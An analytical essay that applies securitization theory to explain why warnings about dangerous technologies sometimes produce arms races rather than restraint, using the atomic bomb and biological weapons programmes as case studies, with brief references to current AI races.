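# When warnings about a dangerous technology lead to arms races instead of restraint

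## How a warning can lead to a race

People who warn of a dangerous technology usually want restraint, meaning a limit on developing, testing, holding or using it that a state accepts and largely keeps. Sometimes they get it, but sometimes a government takes the warning just as seriously and builds the technology faster, in secret and under military control, because it fears that a rival will build it first. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) now face this problem, but most of the evidence on it is older and comes from weapons.

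The history of nuclear weapons includes an example of each outcome. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and gave reasons to think that Germany was interested. Six years later the United States had built atomic bombs and dropped two on Japan. In the late 1950s other scientists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, warned that fallout from bomb tests was carrying radioactive strontium into milk and children's bones. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The restraint was partial, because they kept testing underground, but they did give up tests that many of their weapons designers wanted to continue.

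Szilard and Einstein warned of a German bomb, while Pauling warned of the tests themselves, including American ones. That difference may help explain why only the first warning led to a race, but the circumstances had also changed. Einstein signed his letter weeks before a world war began. By the time of the test ban treaty, both superpowers had large arsenals and could accept an end to open-air testing.

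### Securitization, step by step

In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard theory of how talk of danger changes what a government may do. They called the process securitization, in which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. The root idea came from Wæver, who compared using the word "security" to making a promise or naming a ship in his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*. In each case, the speaker does something by speaking. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a right to stop it by unusual means.

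The run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the steps.

1. A speaker with some standing makes a claim. The theory's term for this person is the securitizing actor. Here the main ones were George W. Bush and Tony Blair.
2. The claim is that something threatens survival. Bush and Blair said that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use.
3. The speaker says whose survival is at stake. This is the referent object, meaning whatever is supposed to need protection, such as a nation or humanity. For Bush it was chiefly the United States.
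4. An audience accepts the claim or rejects it. Most Americans accepted it.
5. With that acceptance, the government can do what it could not otherwise have justified, in this case invade.

The process worked even though the weapons did not exist. None of the five steps requires a real threat, so they can also lead to a race against rivals who turn out not to be racing.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde insisted on the fourth step. They wrote that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Until then there is only an attempt, which they called a securitizing move. Acceptance matters because a speaker cannot gain emergency powers just by announcing an emergency. Legislators have to vote the money, officials have to carry out the orders and citizens have to put up with the result. Wæver's 1995 version of the theory had leaned towards the opposite view, that an issue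 becomes a security problem when elites declare it one. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka find that the theory still contains both ideas, and that they are in some tension. They also fairly criticize the theory's founders for saying very little about who the audience is.

One later proposal, which Balzacq and colleagues discuss, separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with different expectations. They think the one to look for is the "enabling audience", whose consent lets the government act. Blair never won over British public opinion on Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament, and that was enough. For a dangerous technology, the enabling audience can be as small as a president, a few officials and whoever controls the budget. A government does not consult the public about a secret weapons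 programme. Salience, the attention that the public or a government gives an issue relative to others, is therefore a poor guide to whether securitization has happened. A warning can start a crash programme even if nobody outside one office hears it, and one that fills the newspapers for a year can end in ordinary regulation.

The speaker matters as well. Stritzel (2007) traces much of the theory's ambition to three "facilitating conditions" for success. The claim has to follow the familiar form of a security argument, the speaker needs authority with the audience, and some things, such as tanks on a border, are easier to present as threats than others. Scientists who raise an alarm have technical authority but usually no authority over armies or budgets. Somebody in government has to take up their claim, and that person can change the referent object in the process. For example, a physicist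 might warn that a weapon could destroy cities, and a minister might then warn that it could destroy the nation's own cities if the enemy has it first.

Extraordinary measures are harder to identify than the theory's first version suggests. Rita Floyd notes that the 1998 book lists three marks: an existential threat, emergency action, and changed relations between states or other groups because someone has broken free of the rules. Critics reply that liberal democracies do not always use exceptional powers after declaring a threat. They may instead add a budget line, adopt a secrecy rule or require an export licence. Anyone who looks only for emergency decrees will therefore miss many cases of securitization.

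### Threats and risks

Governments deal with most dangerous technologies under normal rules. They license drugs, inspect chemical plants and argue in public about how much safety is worth paying for. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) distinguishes politicized issues, which stay within the normal rules and open to dispute, from securitized ones, which move outside those rules.

The two approaches also picture harm differently. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* challenged the claim that risk had simply become the new form of security. Drawing on that work, *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) says that a threat implies a direct chain of harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that make some future harm possible. An enemy missile aimed at the capital is a threat, and the natural response is to block whoever is behind it, accepting almost any sacrifice to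 do so. When many laboratories handle dangerous germs carelessly, that is a risk, and the natural response is to change the conditions, usually starting with one's own laboratories.

People who want restraint still use threat language because it gets attention. In a passage that Wæver quotes, Buzan says the appeal of "environmental security" is that the label marks a danger as serious and puts it ahead of other business. Wæver thought the drawbacks outweighed this benefit. When an issue is called a security matter, people tend to look for an attacker and leave defence to the state. He suspected that removing issues from the security agenda would often achieve more than adding them. His model was East–West détente, in which Western governments tried to turn threats into ordinary challenges that the communist regimes could handle without emergency powers. The weakness of this advice is that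 ordinary politics can be slow. It took decades to deal with lead in petrol, and some of the people who warn about new technologies think they have only a few years.

### When humanity is what needs protecting

Buzan and Wæver widened the theory in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Until then they had dealt mostly with what they call the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups cast one another as friends or enemies. Securitization is common at that level because such groups easily see each other as threats and a speaker has a ready audience. A macrosecuritization is a higher-level account of danger that organises many smaller ones. The Cold War was one for each bloc. In the best-known form, humanity securitization, all of humanity needs protection, usually from the technology itself, whereas in national securitization the nation needs protection,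 usually from a rival state.

Rhys Lewis-Jones's *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* quotes the inventors of securitisation theory, who judged that appeals to humankind, over nuclear war and later over the environment, have rarely been able to compete with appeals at the level of states. He shows the two kinds of appeal conflicting over nuclear weapons, which a government that relies on deterrence sees as protecting the nation from its enemy, and which someone trying to protect humanity sees as the danger. There may be a deeper obstacle too. In 1995 Wæver argued that security has no tradition apart from the state, since its habits, its institutions and the meaning of the word all developed around national defence. Campaigners who talk about the security of humankind are therefore using a concept that states developed for use against each other.

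The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears built a theory on this difficulty. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) had argued that treating threats to human survival as matters of national security could make them worse. In his doctoral dissertation, completed shortly before his death in 2023, he asked why states so often fail to act against such threats. He considered ten attempts to warn of dangers to humanity as a whole and studied three closely: the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014.

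Sears starts from the fact that no world body has the authority to declare an emergency for humanity, so the great powers decide between them whether there is one. Inside each power, a humanity narrative competes with a national narrative. Leaders who believe the humanity narrative see a danger they share with the other powers, so joint limits look like protection. If they believe the national narrative instead, safety means staying ahead of the other side, and limiting their own programme looks dangerous. Sears argues that the national narrative tends to win among great powers because they fear each other more than they fear the technology.

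He names three variables that tilt the contest:

- the stability of the distribution of power in the international system. A state that expects a rival to overtake it has more reason to treat a new technology as a way of holding its place.
- the power and interests of domestic actors. Armed services, laboratories, ministries and scientists all press their own accounts of the danger on the officials who must agree, and some have much better access than others.
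- the beliefs of political leaders about threats. Two presidents with the same briefing may come away afraid of different things.

The cases will show whether these variables fit the record, but one difficulty is already clear, which is that the two narratives are not always rivals. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that protecting humanity will succeed only where states come to see it as their own national interest. The test ban fits that argument fairly well, since strontium from the tests was in American milk. On this view, appeals to humanity may matter less than whether a government thinks it can protect its people by beating a rival or only by making an agreement with one. Hobson and Corry also object that whoever speaks for humanity may be serving the interests of a few powerful states.

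### The security dilemma

National securitization takes only one frightened government, but a race, in which rivals speed up development because each fears the other will get there first, takes at least two. The security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950, explains how they frighten each other. Steps that one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, so both arm even if neither wanted a fight. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell which of the two a state is preparing for. Secret research easily meets the second condition, because a laboratory working on protection against a weapon can look from outside just like one working on the weapon. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that modellers of AI competition have added two features from patent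 races, uncertainty and an advantage for whoever arrives first.

A state that is unsure what a rival is doing can enter a mistaken race, starting a crash programme to compete with a rival programme that is absent or much smaller than believed. The race can become real if the supposed rival sees the crash programme and responds with its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a possible early stage of this process, in which only Washington so far appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

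### Four outcomes and three routes

People who complain that a warning backfired can mean quite different things, and securitization theory does not distinguish between them. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that the theory explains why AI has become a security issue but is weak on how governments then put that into practice.

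Four outcomes need separate names because one can occur without the others. Racing is the speeding up just described. Secrecy means that a government classifies research or restricts who may work on it and publish it. Military capture means that military or intelligence bodies take control of a technology, or of policy on it, from civilian ones. Restraint is what most people who raise an alarm hope for. The United States, for example, raced the Soviet Union to the Moon through a civilian agency and on live television. One outcome can also encourage another, and secrecy is the most likely to do so. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), on artificial general intelligence, argues that people resist abstract talk of threats when they can compare it with their own experience. Once a state moves the work behind a security perimeter, people lose that experience and resist the next claim of a threat less. A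 rival's secrecy also hides how small its programme is.

A warning can lead to a race by three routes. The most direct is that it names a rival. Wæver cites the political theorist Daniel Deudney on how deeply the idea of the nation is bound up with war and with "us vs. them" thinking, and adds that such thinking draws attention away from one's own part in the problem. He also describes security as a field about opposed wills, in which one side tries to impose itself on another. An accident has no will. Neither does fallout. An alarm without a villain therefore sits awkwardly in a defence ministry until someone supplies one, and a warning that already contains a hostile power saves everybody the trouble. (AI is an odd case, because some of those who warn about it expect the technology itself to act against people.)

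A warning can also advertise the technology's power. To persuade a government that something could kill a million people, a scientist has to describe what it can do, and a weapons planner may take that description as a reason to build it. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an "attention hazard", the risk that pointing out a danger leads someone who would otherwise have overlooked it to pursue it. This can happen even if the warning doesn't mention a rival. The effect should be largest when the idea is obscure and cheap to try, and close to zero when every competent ministry already knows about it from published research.

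The last way a warning can lead to a race is by putting the issue in the hands of security agencies. Wæver cites Richard Moss, who feared that calling environmental change a security threat would bring a centralised state response suited to organised violence from abroad and little else, and might even militarise the problem. An agency that exists to defend the nation will ask how an enemy could use a new technology, and soon afterwards how the nation could use it against an enemy, even if the person who gave the warning raised neither question. Officials sometimes seek out the issue themselves, because declaring something a security matter is a well-tried way to take control of it.

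Einstein and Szilard took two of these routes in one short letter by naming Germany and describing the bomb. It is often hard to tell afterwards which route prompted the response. People who warn can avoid some routes more easily than others. They can choose not to mention a rival, but they can hardly leave out what the technology does, and they have little say over who ends up with the document.

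### What to ask of each case

Comparing cases means asking the same four questions about each one. Who warned, what did they say was threatened, and by whom? What did governments then do? What would probably have happened without the warning? Where do historians or analysts disagree? The answers to the first two are mostly in the archives. Whether the warning deserves any blame or credit depends on the answer to the third, which is also what historians and analysts tend to disagree about.

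A race can follow a warning without being caused by it. Very often both have a common cause, because the discovery that alarms scientists also reaches governments by other channels. After chemists in Berlin published their evidence for the splitting of uranium in January 1939, officials in several countries looked into a bomb within about two years, though only one government had a letter from Einstein. Officials who already want a programme can also quote a warning to justify it, and would have found another justification without it. People remember Einstein's letter because a bomb came after it, but forget warnings that officials filed away, so warnings seem to lead to races more often than they do. Some warnings only bring forward a programme that would have started anyway. Starting a year sooner may matter enormously in wartime, but it is a smaller effect than causing the programme.

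In securitization theory, one suggested way to tell when an audience has accepted a threat is to look for a change in policy. Balzacq and colleagues point out that policies change by degrees, so the test gives no clear answer. It is also circular when used to explain a new weapons programme, because the programme would be both the proof that securitization took place and the thing securitization is supposed to explain.

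A warning is less likely to have been a cause if planning or spending had begun before it, or if states that never received it did the same thing. It is more likely to have been one if officials cited it in private, where they had no audience to impress, or if a stalled decision moved soon after it arrived. Even with such evidence, the answer to the third question is always an estimate. The same caution applies to cases where restraint followed a warning. Pauling's campaign came before the test ban, but so did the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which gave Washington and Moscow a separate reason to want an agreement.

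## The atomic bomb: the warning of 1939 and the scientists' campaign of 1945 and 1946

Physicists warned about the atomic bomb twice in seven years, and many of the same people took part both times. In 1939 a few of them told the American government that Germany might build one. In 1945 and 1946 a much larger group told the American public that other countries soon would, and that only international control could prevent a ruinous arms race. The government built the bomb but never got international control. The scientists were less responsible for either result than the apparent success of their warning about an enemy and failure of their warning about the weapon itself suggest.

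### From a letter to a crash programme

In his *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein wrote that work by Szilard and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi might turn uranium into an important source of energy, and that bombs were conceivable, "though much less certain". Such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, he thought, but one carried by boat might destroy a port. He asked Roosevelt only to appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and find money for experiments that universities were funding from their own budgets. He did not ask anyone to build a weapon. He ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating some of the American work.

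War broke out in Europe, and the letter did not reach Roosevelt until mid-October. He set up a small committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, which obtained $6,000 for Fermi and Szilard's experiments. In May 1941, twenty-one months after Einstein signed the letter, the physicist Arthur Compton still had to recommend a more intense effort in *Report of the Uranium Committee*, and he recommended it only for the next six months.

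A British calculation prompted Washington to act. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from the Nazis working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need pounds of the rare isotope uranium-235, not the tons of uranium most physicists had assumed. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to check. In July 1941 the committee concluded that about 25 pounds would be enough and that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It added, in the text held by the Nuclear Museum, that no nation would care to risk being without such a weapon. Its evidence about Germany was thin. The Germans had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, which the committee had come to think was of little use for a wartime bomb. But the committee noted that the Germans might have realised this too, and that the British lines of work were "likely to suggest themselves to any capable physicist".

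Briggs locked the British papers in his safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had worked with the committee, found this out when he visited that August and went round the country lobbying Briggs's colleagues. The news reached James Conant, the president of Harvard, who helped to run American war research. The Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes Conant admitting in September that he had wanted to shelve the uranium project until after the war. Now that he had plans for a definite weapon, he said, "we must do it first". On 9 October Roosevelt approved a full programme, which became the Manhattan Project.

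The German army, by contrast, gave up control of uranium research early in 1942, and in June the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years. Speer settled for modest work on a reactor. General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project that September, so the American programme was accelerating just as Germany, the rival that justified it, stopped pursuing a bomb.

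### Was it a mistaken race?

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, argues that good and very clever people pushed for a crash programme because they mistakenly believed they were racing Hitler. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay written as a warning to people who work on AI, pairs the case with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious programmes during the war, so there was nobody to deter. The main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. The project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year, and Belfield doubts that any government would have found it so easy to justify in peacetime. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in March 1953, agreement on controlling it might have been easier.

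Belfield says the scientists were arguably right given what they knew, and it is hard to disagree. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Germany had uranium, heavy water and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive. Preston (2017), a history of Allied intelligence on the German work, describes officials who had only fragments of evidence and did not learn that there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered. A reader who replied to Belfield's essay argued more generally that people this uncertain about an enemy have to consider what happens if their worst guess is correct. In this case, the worst guess was a Nazi monopoly on the bomb.

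The Allies can be criticised for not looking very hard for evidence about the German bomb. The US Army's mission to investigate it only started work in Italy at the end of 1943, and it was another year before it captured papers in Strasbourg that more or less settled the matter. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) makes a less convincing criticism. It claims that by summer 1942 the British could tell the German work was only exploratory, because the heavy water was going to scattered laboratories, and that they failed to tell Washington. Scattered laboratories are weak evidence, since American work was scattered too until 1942. The article also wrongly says the United States had not yet started its own programme by that summer, at least eight months after Roosevelt's decision.

 

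The ten-year delay is the weakest part of Belfield's case. Einstein's letter on its own probably sped up the bomb by months at most. Britain began a concerted programme before anyone else, without a letter from Einstein, and Frisch and Peierls's calculation would have reached Washington anyway. There is a much stronger case that the MAUD report sped up the bomb. A stalled decision moved within weeks of its arrival, and Conant gave his reason in private. But the report was as much a feasibility study as a warning, and the committee's remark that no nation would risk going without the weapon applied to any enemy, so it would still have applied in 1946 with the Soviet Union as the rival. The Soviets were also becoming interested independently. In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, which he took to mean that someone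 was building a bomb. Szilard had been one of the first to urge physicists not to publish. A delay of a few years seems more plausible than ten.

Another reader complained that Belfield had picked two cases that suited him. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to show that mistaken races are typical. Governments also underestimate their rivals. After the war, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It took four, with a good deal of help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

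### Why almost nobody left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, is the only scientist known to have left it for reasons of conscience. In an interview reproduced in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says that when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had long since abandoned their project, he decided his presence was no longer justified and resigned. American officials nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to a summary of another interview at Digital Commonwealth.

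Secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because many of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos had heard the same news. Rotblat recalled in 1985 that most of them told him they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. The project had begun in response to the German threat, but by then it had also acquired purposes that did not depend on that threat. Two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should help to win the war sooner, and that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons, though he did not name a rival there.

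### The campaign for international control

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and visited Los Alamos while the Americans were still building the bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), he turned at once to the arms race that would follow when the Soviet Union had a bomb too. In 1944 he urged Winston Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project and open talks. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that he mainly left the impression that he might be a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

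In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department a report. McGowan notes that Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it. The committee argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to stop one. It proposed demonstrating the bomb somewhere uninhabited first. Compton forwarded the report with a covering letter pointing out that it did not mention the lives the bomb might save. In July Szilard and 68 colleagues petitioned President Harry Truman, who did not see the petition before the bombing. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* concludes that none of these early efforts succeeded.

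After Hiroshima the scientists could go to the public. They formed a national federation and founded the Bulletin, with Rabinowitch as an editor. According to Smith's history of the movement, *A peril and a hope* (1965), they mainly argued that nobody could monopolise the bomb, that no effective defence against it existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilization. They presented the weapon itself as the danger, which makes their campaign one of the purest cases of humanity securitization.

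The scientists set out to frighten the public. "I write this to frighten you," the chemist Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's* in January 1946. In *One World or None*, a bestselling collection of essays published that March, the physicist Philip Morrison described what he had seen in Hiroshima as if it had happened in Manhattan. A Chicago radio station broadcast an account of an imagined atomic attack after which troops closed the city. The historian Paul Boyer found evidence in the scientists' letters that they had planned this approach. His book *Fallout* (1998) quotes the office manager of the Chicago group advising a speaker to "scare them a little" and include some science along the way. Bohr disliked the approach and wanted the scientists to say more about what countries could gain by cooperating.

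For a few months the scientists' campaign seemed to be working. Zaidi and Dafoe think that public fear and the scientists' new prestige helped a radical plan get a serious hearing in Washington. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, published the plan in March 1946. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, drafted most of it. Because they did not trust inspection alone, they proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. The authority would spread the plants among countries so that none would gain much by seizing those on its own soil. Countries could run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs, but other scientists soon attacked this idea, and denaturing never worked as hoped. The United States would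 hand over its bombs only as the last step.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch changed it, insisting on swift punishment for violators and an end to the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium to come first. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to make a deal. Days after Baruch presented the plan in June, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that all countries ban atomic weapons and that the United States destroy its own within three months. In July, with the talks under way, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini atoll. The commission approved the plan in December with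 ten votes in favour, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended the effort.

### Why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and would not let foreign inspectors roam the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. On the American side, Baruch and his team preferred no deal to one that required large concessions, because they expected to stay ahead for decades. Both sides also faced a problem that better diplomats could not have removed. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown it where to bomb, and anything less would have left room for a secret programme.

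Historians still argue about how sincere the offer was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, issued as Congress looked ahead to a second round of strategic arms talks in the 1970s, presents the offer as an early and serious attempt at control. Others have called it an obvious propaganda ploy. Historians also disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet spying changed American policy. But few think a better campaign by the scientists would have saved the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin died in the autumn of 1945. That gives some support to Belfield's hope for a later bomb, although his version also requires that Stalin's successors would have been willing to admit inspectors.

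### The 1946 Act

The scientists did win a fight at home. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which had the army's backing and would have given officers a large part in running atomic energy. About thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to lobby against it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and in August 1946 Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act, which put the laboratories, factories and bombs under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The act limited military control, and without the scientists the army might well have got its bill.

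Secrecy still grew. In February 1946 someone, possibly Groves, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and support fell for both civilian control and international agreement. Congress rewrote the section of McMahon's bill on the "dissemination" of information as one on its "control". The final Act created a category called restricted data, which covered the design and use of atomic weapons, the production of their materials and the use of those materials for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the commission decided otherwise, and passing it on with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. According to a Physics World review of a history of nuclear secrecy, a permanent system of this kind did not seem normal in 1945. The Act also cut Britain off from this information. Britain had helped to build the bomb and now began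 building its own.

Boyer says the Act created only the "appearance" of civilian control. That is a little harsh, but the civilian commission spent much of its early years making weapons, so keeping the generals out did not stop the arms race. The campaign for civilian control also took attention away from international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, thought that scientists put far more effort in 1946 into civilian control than into examining their government's plans for international control.

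### Did fear feed the arsenal?

Boyer makes the more serious charge that the campaign's main effect was "probably" to build support for stockpiling atomic weapons. In his account, the scientists taught Americans how terrible the bomb was but failed to persuade them that negotiation was the solution, and frightened people concluded that they had better own more bombs than anyone else. Rabinowitch had come to much the same view by January 1951, when he wrote in the Bulletin that scientists had left the public "half-educated" and, in trying to frighten people into being rational, had frightened many into "abject fear or blind hatred".

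The spy scare is the best evidence for this. People who had spent months hearing that one bomb could destroy their city had good reason to panic at the idea that Soviet agents were stealing the plans. The scientists' campaign had made them afraid of the bomb, and the newspapers now directed that fear at the Soviet Union.

The timing fits less well elsewhere. In September 1945, before the campaign had properly begun, about 70 per cent of Americans already opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. There was also not much of a stockpile for the public to support. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and thirteen a year later, and the number was so secret that even Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had the opposite worry to Boyer's. They warned in one report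 that dwelling on the horrors of atomic war could weaken democratic peoples while people in police states remained unaware of them. Boyer acknowledges that Soviet conduct and anti-communism helped destroy the scientists' influence.

His strongest example is the hydrogen bomb, which the public overwhelmingly supported in 1950. But the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb the previous August, and the public did not make the decision. Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi had all advised against a crash programme. On 31 January Truman met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked to review the question. He asked them whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. The officials said yes, so he told them to go ahead, and the public found out later that day.

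## Biological weapons: programmes started out of fear, and one that was given up

Governments considering biological weapons, which deliberately spread disease among people, animals or crops, usually asked whether a rival could build them. Truman had asked the same question about the hydrogen bomb, but these governments had much less evidence with which to answer it. A germ weapons laboratory can look like any other medical laboratory, and it needs no uranium. In the 1940s Britain and the United States armed against a German programme that hardly existed. In the 1970s Soviet officials told their scientists they had to match a secret American programme, although the United States had given its programme up.

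### Steed's German documents

In July 1934 the journalist Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of *The Times*, wrote a magazine article about what he said were secret German papers. The Spectator's *Poison Germs in War* summarised his claim that an "Air Gas Attack Department" in Berlin had been studying since 1931 how to attack the underground railways of London and Paris with germs or gas. *Germs as New War Weapon*, a newspaper report of the time, quotes him as finding "no serious reason to doubt" that the papers were genuine. The German government denied that the papers or the department existed and, according to another report, *War Horrors*, called the article "a crime against Europe and humanity". When a member of Parliament asked what Britain would do, Stanley Baldwin replied that he had seen the allegations and that Germany had denied them (Hansard, 1934).

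Steed named both a victim and an attacker in his warning, which made it easy for a defence ministry to use. General Sir Ian Hamilton objected to this in a letter that *Modern Warfare* reprinted. He said that every general staff in Europe prepared for war "to the last bottle of poison", and that if war came it would be the fault of people who persuaded nations that their neighbours meant them harm. Hamilton was badly wrong about Hitler's Germany in general, but he was closer to the truth than Steed on germ weapons.

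Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, took up the question inside the British government. The bacteriologists he consulted doubted that germs would make an effective weapon, but in 1936 the committee set up a subcommittee on bacteriological warfare, with Hankey as chair. For the rest of the decade it worked mainly on precautions such as vaccine stocks and emergency public health laboratories. Britain began research on biological weapons at Porton Down only in 1940, when it was already at war. Two years later its scientists were testing anthrax on Gruinard, a Scottish island that stayed off limits until 1990. By 1944 Britain had a stock of weapons meant for German cattle and had ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the United States, but the war ended before American factories could supply them.

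The American programme began in 1942 under George Merck, who ran a drug company. A catalogue at the University of Oxford records that Merck cited Steed's "highly sensational article" in a history of the programme's early work. But he wrote that history in November 1944, when the programme was more than two years old. His citation proves that American planners knew about Steed's claims, but it is little evidence of whether they acted on them.

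German agents infected Allied horses and mules during the First World War, but Germany's biological weapons effort in the Second World War was small. France had started a programme in the 1920s because it feared Germany, and German scientists began their own work after finding the remains of the French programme in 1940. Hitler banned offensive research in 1942, although a few officials around Heinrich Himmler kept small projects going. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Heinrich Kliewe, a leading German specialist, spent part of the war collecting information, some of it wrong, from Soviet prisoners about the Soviet programme.

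The Allied build-up was therefore another mistaken race, at least with Germany. Japan did have a large programme, but Britain and the United States built theirs mostly with Germany in mind. Steed deserves only a little of the blame. His article probably helped put the subject on Hankey's agenda, though historians have not settled whether his papers were genuine. But the next six years were mostly spent on public health planning, and war with Germany would have been reason enough to start weapons research in 1940. By then Frederick Banting, the Canadian who had shared a Nobel Prize for insulin, was also urging London to take germ warfare seriously.

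### Did the ban advertise the weapon?

In June 1925, nine years before Steed's article, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, points out that because the protocol belonged to the laws of war, it did not limit acquiring or stockpiling these weapons. Several countries signed it and still built them.

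According to a popular story, the ban itself started the worst of these programmes, but this seems to rest on later accounts of what Ishii Shiro thought, not on anything he is known to have written in the 1920s. Ishii, the Japanese army doctor who later led Unit 731, is supposed to have reasoned that if the whole world was willing to outlaw such weapons, they must be worth having. If the story is true, it is an early example of an attention hazard. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* repeats it, but also gives him another motive, that bacteria would cost less than conventional arms. Ishii was also a promoter trying to win over his superiors, and a treaty signed by the great powers was useful for that even if he had already made up his mind.

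Ishii's larger scheme depended on Japan's 1931 occupation of Manchuria, which gave him space, secrecy and prisoners. His unit killed thousands of people in experiments, and Japanese forces spread plague in Chinese cities. After the war the United States, which had started its own programme out of fear of Germany, gave Ishii immunity from prosecution in return for his results.

The Soviet Union also began an offensive programme after the Protocol. In 1928, the year the Protocol came into force, a secret decree ordered the Soviet army to prepare for both offensive and defensive germ warfare. Zilinskas traces the decision to the suffering of Russian troops from German gas in the First World War and to the typhus that followed. Between 1918 and 1922 the new Soviet republic had 20 to 30 million cases, about a tenth of them fatal. Its leaders had learned what disease could do to an army from experience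 rather than from a treaty. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov announced that although his country still observed the ban, it was "fully prepared" to use such weapons against an enemy that used them first. His Kremlin colleagues thought this a gross indiscretion, because the Soviet Union was supposed to be interested only in defence.

### Why Nixon gave them up

The United States kept its programme after 1945 and spent a quarter of a century turning it into a usable weapon. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that President Richard Nixon ended the programme when that work had just succeeded. On 25 November 1969 he renounced all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and in February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living things make. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stock.

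Scientists had been warning about these weapons for several years. Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, had persuaded more than 5,000 of them to sign a petition against developing biological weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and Congress held hearings on chemical and biological weapons together. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had been Meselson's colleague at Harvard. They ran into each other at an airport soon after Nixon took office, and Kissinger asked for his views.

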